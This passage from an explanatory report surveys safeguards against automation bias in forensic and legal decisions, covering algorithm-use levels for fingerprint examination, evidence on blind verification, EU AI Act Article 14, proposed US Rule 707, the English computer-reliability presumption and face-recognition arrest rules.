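Most of these safeguards are based on the assumption that a person should make the final decision. Swofford and Champod set out six levels of algorithm use for fingerprints and similar evidence, from none to full automation.

| Level | When the algorithm is used | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | Never, except to search a database | The examiner |
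| 1. Assistance | After the examiner forms an opinion, if she wishes | The examiner |
| 2. Quality control | After the examiner forms an opinion, in every case | The examiner, if the algorithm supports her; written rules settle conflicts |
| 3. Informed evaluation | Before the examiner forms an opinion | The algorithm, if the examiner supports it; written rules settle conflicts |
| 4. Algorithm dominated | As the basis for the conclusion | The algorithm; the examiner checks that its use is appropriate |
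| 5. Algorithm only | As the basis for the conclusion | The algorithm, with no human involvement |

They recommend starting at Level 1 and moving up gradually, with Level 2 or 3 as a realistic target for marks from crime scenes. They think Level 5 is practical only for high-quality prints, such as a full set taken in custody and compared with a set already on file.

The experiments on timing favour Level 2 over Level 3. At Level 2, the examiner forms her own opinion before she sees the algorithm's answer, so the laboratory has two fairly independent results. At Level 3, she sees the answer first. Swofford and Champod see an advantage in letting her use the algorithm's output when she evaluates the evidence. That may improve her accuracy, but her opinion is then no longer independent, so her agreement is weaker confirmation.

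Level 1 has a different weakness. An examiner can skip the algorithm when she is most confident, or ignore it when its result conflicts with hers, and nobody has to resolve the conflict.

Some scientists would go further than Level 2. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called for forensic methods that a machine could carry out, or that people could carry out with little or no judgement. Research on risk assessment gives this proposal some support. Oberlader and Verschuere cite several studies in which professionals who overrode risk scales made the final assessments less accurate. They also describe an experiment by Daniel Murrie and colleagues in which trained practitioners rated an offender as more dangerous if they thought the prosecution had hired them. The bias was smaller, but did not disappear, when the practitioners used a highly standardised scale rather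 than one that left more to their judgement.

Less discretion is safer when the question is narrow, the inputs are clear and researchers have measured the tool's errors on similar cases. Comparing two complete sets of prints meets these conditions, but deciding bail does not. In Dane County, the commissioner's own bail decisions appeared better than the instrument's recommendations. Child protection staff in Allegheny County also caught many scores that a software fault had made too low. A fully automated system would have acted on those scores.

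Greater automation carries legal risks as well. Swofford and Champod point out that at Level 2, a court that rejects the algorithm can probably still hear the examiner's opinion. At Level 4 or 5, rejecting it may leave the prosecution with no evidence. At Level 5, there is also no expert to question about how the algorithm reached its result.

### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The ranking below reflects how well the evidence supports each safeguard as a way to prevent errors. A low-ranked safeguard may still turn out to be useful.

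| Rank | Safeguard | Main evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholding irrelevant information | Clear benefit in a randomised experiment, and evidence that such information sways experts | Laypeople; fingerprint examiners |
| 2 | Judging before seeing the output | Better first judgements in several experiments, but mixed effects on final decisions | Laypeople |
| 3 | Blind verification | Indirect: people move towards an answer they already know | Mostly laypeople |
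| 4 | Stating the tool's accuracy | Less harm from bad advice, but less benefit from good advice | Mostly students |
| 5 | Explanations | Conflicting results, with more promise where users can check them quickly | Laypeople and law students |
| 6 | Hiding scores or shuffling lists | Unclear benefit, and shuffling may cause missed matches | Laypeople; fingerprint examiners |
| 7 | General warnings and training | Little evidence of protection against bias | Jurors, laypeople and passport officers |

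Fillers and planted errors are hard to place in this order because they are better supported as ways to measure mistakes than to prevent them. They are therefore useful for testing the other safeguards. A laboratory could randomly assign cases to blind or ordinary verification, plant marks of known origin among them, and count the false identifications, missed matches and hours of work under each method.

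## Legal rules against overreliance and secrecy

A laboratory can choose to adopt blind verification or hide a similarity score. Courts and legislatures have mostly tried other methods, each based on an assumption about how people judge. For oversight duties, the assumption is that a person who understands a machine can catch its mistakes. Admissibility rules rely on judges to keep unreliable output from juries, and disclosure rules rely on the other side to find errors. Under the English presumption that computers work properly, somebody has to point to a fault, on the assumption that faults are rare enough to justify this. Rules against arresting people on a face match alone rely on the police to look for evidence independent of the match.

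### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) explains that these include systems that help judicial authorities find facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case. The Act also lists police systems that search for a face, evaluate evidence or assess the risk that someone will offend.

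Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and ignore or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the court or police force that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

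The most specific rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for an unknown face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. In the face experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers accepted about 25 per cent of non-matching pairs that carried a wrong label. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would accept a false match about 6 per cent of the time, but if the second followed the first, the figure would stay at 25 per cent. The article does not explicitly require the second reviewer to be unaware of the first one's answer. Police and border authorities can also be exempted if the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

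None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin for court and police systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for court and police systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The duties may not apply to some tools at all. Gültekin-Várkonyi notes that systems based on fixed rules may not meet the legal definition of AI, even though they can affect litigants just as much. A risk score that adds up points for nine factors could be exempt for this reason.

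Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Yiling Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies require. He reviewed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools and to blame the person overseeing them when something goes wrong. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

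A defender of the Act can argue that people correct machines under the right conditions, and that Article 14 largely requires creating those conditions. In Allegheny County, child protection staff noticed many scores that were too low, partly because they could look up the family's records themselves. A provider that gives overseers nothing to check an output against arguably violates Article 14, even if the overseers are well trained.

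This is a good answer for tools whose output people can check, but it does not fully meet Green's objection. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Its only requirement on automation bias is that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and the German dice experiments suggest that awareness may not help much.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

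American federal courts screen technical evidence mainly through Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. The rule covers any AI tool the expert used, but it is less clear what happens when nobody calls an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, gives the example of a face recognition result presented by someone who only ran the software. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

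Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version released for public comment in August 2025. Under that version, "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert had to meet Rule 702's requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same evidence. The proposal exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

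Many of the objections concerned these two phrases. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, complained that the committee's example of a simple instrument, a mercury thermometer, is not a machine-generated device and is very different from a Google Maps search. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, critics also feared that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants.

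People also disagreed about whether the problem exists. Testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules called it improbable that anyone would risk presenting such evidence without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that this already happens, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general. Under the new draft, a party would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether developers validated the system in conditions similar to those of the case, and whether independent evaluators could examine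 it.

In the dispute between Rudin and the reliabilists, the note also treats inspectability as the normal requirement but allows a good record to replace it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party relying on it has not proved it reliable. The party can overcome this through an expert who explains how the system was trained and shows, for instance with validation studies, that it makes few errors.

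Rule 707 is not law and may never be. The committee decided not to recommend action "at this time", a less final outcome than Bellin's abstract gives when it says the rule failed to survive the comment period. The committee also decided to consult technology experts in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at that meeting, on 15 October, struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project by early November. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

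Even if Rule 707 takes effect, it will not cover many of the decisions in which people might overrely on a machine. Under Rule 1101, most of the federal evidence rules do not apply to arrest warrants, bail or sentencing. Rule 707 would therefore not cover a risk score in a sentencing report or a face match that only leads police to a suspect.

### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose.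 Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for the repeal in 1999.

A defendant can rebut the presumption that software was working correctly. According to the Expert Witness Institute, once someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on it has to prove that it was. Defendants can find it hard to show a possible fault because the party relying on the software usually holds the error records. The subpostmasters could not get the data they needed to challenge Horizon, so the burden of proof seldom shifted.

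The presumption also works poorly for estimates. A face recognition system with a false positive rate of 10 per cent can return the wrong man while working as designed, so proof that it was operating correctly would not show that the match was right.

In January 2025 the ministry asked for views on reform. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, told Computer Weekly that a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence can devastate lives. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, wants prosecutors and software developers to carry the burden of proving reliability. According to *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* in the Law Society Gazette (Ireland), the ministry worried that making prosecutors prove that every device worked would slow cases down. It therefore proposed that any change should apply only to evidence that software generates,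 not to what a device merely records.

That line could be hard to draw, because Horizon recorded each sale but also calculated the balance that prosecutors used as proof of a loss. A narrower reform would require a party to disclose the system's known faults and error logs before relying on the presumption. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the government does not appear to have published a response by late 2026, so the presumption still stands.

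### Disclosure and arrests after a face match

Disclosure rules give the defence the means to find faults. In June 2023, the New Jersey appeal court that had decided *Pickett* extended disclosure to face recognition in *State v. Arteaga*. Police investigating an armed robbery had searched New Jersey's own system without success, so they sent the footage to New York police. The New York search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and witnesses then picked him out of photo arrays.

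Arteaga's lawyers asked for the name of the software, its error rates, the other candidates it returned, any edited versions of the image, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused. The appeal court reversed that decision because the information was relevant to the reliability of the search and to Arteaga's guilt or innocence. The ruling binds trial judges in New Jersey but not courts in other states.

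The list of other candidates could be especially useful to the defence. If it included a man who looked just as much like the robber and lived near the shop, the defence could suggest him as another suspect. But the defence needs time and expert help to use such material. Waters argues that case-by-case litigation is poorly suited to automated forensic tools.

Disclosure rules also do not help someone who does not know about the search. Washington State's face recognition law addresses this by requiring agencies to tell defendants about the search before trial. This notice still comes too late to prevent a wrongful arrest like Angela Lipps's.

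Rules on arrest can protect people earlier. Washington does not allow a face match alone to establish probable cause. Maryland passed a similar law in 2024, three years after police there had Kimberlee Williams arrested. It requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, it will prohibit police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from a later search of recorded images.

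Rules that forbid police from using a face recognition match as the "sole" basis for an arrest have a weakness, because detectives can add a line-up that may only repeat the software's comparison. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams is stricter and forbids arrests based only on a match and such a line-up. An alibi check or a phone record would give the police information that the match did not.

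### Guidance to judges

Guidance on judges' own use of AI leaves most of the checking to the judge. In England and Wales, the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, revised in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name. It suggests AI may help with summaries and administrative work but does not recommend it for legal analysis, or for research the judge cannot verify. Judges do not generally have to disclose that they used AI, so a litigant may never learn that it helped to prepare a judgment.

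In July 2025, the US federal courts issued interim guidance that cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and tells users to verify its output independently. The guidance assumes that judges will check carefully because they remain responsible. Yet two federal judges withdrew rulings that summer after errors got through, even though they were responsible for those rulings. A rule that somebody other than the drafter must open every cited case would be easier to enforce than a general duty to take care.

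Non-binding guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council warns judges against both accepting fabricated recordings and dismissing real ones just because deepfakes exist, according to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026). The guidance cites an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

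### Judicial review of an official who copied the machine

In England and Wales, someone affected by a public body's decision can ask a court to review whether it was lawful. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Tatiana Kazim and Joe Tomlinson identify three existing grounds for review that might apply when an official merely adopted a machine's output.

The first concerns what the official considered. A parole board that looked only at a risk score might have ignored a relevant factor, such as a prisoner's recent illness. If the board used a score designed for another kind of decision, it might have relied on an irrelevant factor.

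An official also may not fetter her discretion by treating a policy or someone else's view as if it settled the matter. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 1970 case, *Lavender*, in which the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the decision because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. The same problem could arise if an official let a machine decide. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025), in *AI bias*, similarly describe excessive deference as either restricting discretion or improperly transferring authority.

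The third ground is the duty of inquiry, which requires an official to take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts. An official who accepts a score without opening the file might breach this duty.

These grounds have an advantage over Rule 707 because they do not require a definition of AI. They apply equally to an official who copies a colleague, and people may defer to colleagues just as readily as to algorithms. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch studies by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in total. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction about a teacher's performance when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert. In the third study, civil servants followed the algorithm less, possibly because of a recent scandal over an algorithm used by the Dutch tax authorities.

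Courts had not yet applied the grounds to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, and proof would be difficult. If an official's reasons omit an important fact, a claimant can point to the omission without having to explain it. It is much harder to show that an official who gave full reasons deferred to the system. Even if every case the system flags as high risk ends in refusal, the official might have refused them all anyway, so the claimant would need to know how the official decided similar cases without the flag. The public body may not have collected that data, or may not publish it.

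### How the rules compare with the tested safeguards

| Rule | Closest tested safeguard | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | General warnings and training, which have little support | That people who know about the bias can resist it |
| Two reviewers for a face match (Article 14) | Blind verification, which has indirect support | That the second reviewer judges independently |
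| Validation in similar conditions (draft Rule 707) | Stating a tool's accuracy, which has some support | That judges can tell a good validation study from a poor one |
| Computer presumption | None | That a defendant can find evidence of a fault |
| Disclosure (*Arteaga*) | None | That defence lawyers have the time and skill to use it |
| No arrest on a match alone | None, though probability theory supports requiring independent evidence | That police will look beyond a line-up |
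| Judges must verify AI output | Links to evidence, which may help | That judges will check a fluent draft closely |
| Judicial review | None | That a claimant can prove deference |

The draft note to Rule 707 also suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) shows that the committee had tentatively approved such an instruction the year before. Experiments on inadmissible evidence give little reason to expect the instruction to have much effect.

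Nearly all of these rules also guard only against relying too much on algorithms, not against relying on them too little. Article 14 mentions overreliance but not algorithm aversion, and Poama and Fosch-Villaronga observe that legal scholars have no established account of what aversion means for the law. An official who ignores an accurate tool may make worse decisions without breaching any of the oversight duties.

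None of the rules in the table requires examiners to work without irrelevant case information, which is the safeguard with the best experimental support. Nor does any rule require them to record their opinion before they see the machine's answer. Lawmakers could add this second requirement to Article 14's two-person check in one sentence. Courts could then compare each reviewer's opinions before and after seeing the match, which would give them some of the evidence of deference to the machine that judicial review now lacks.
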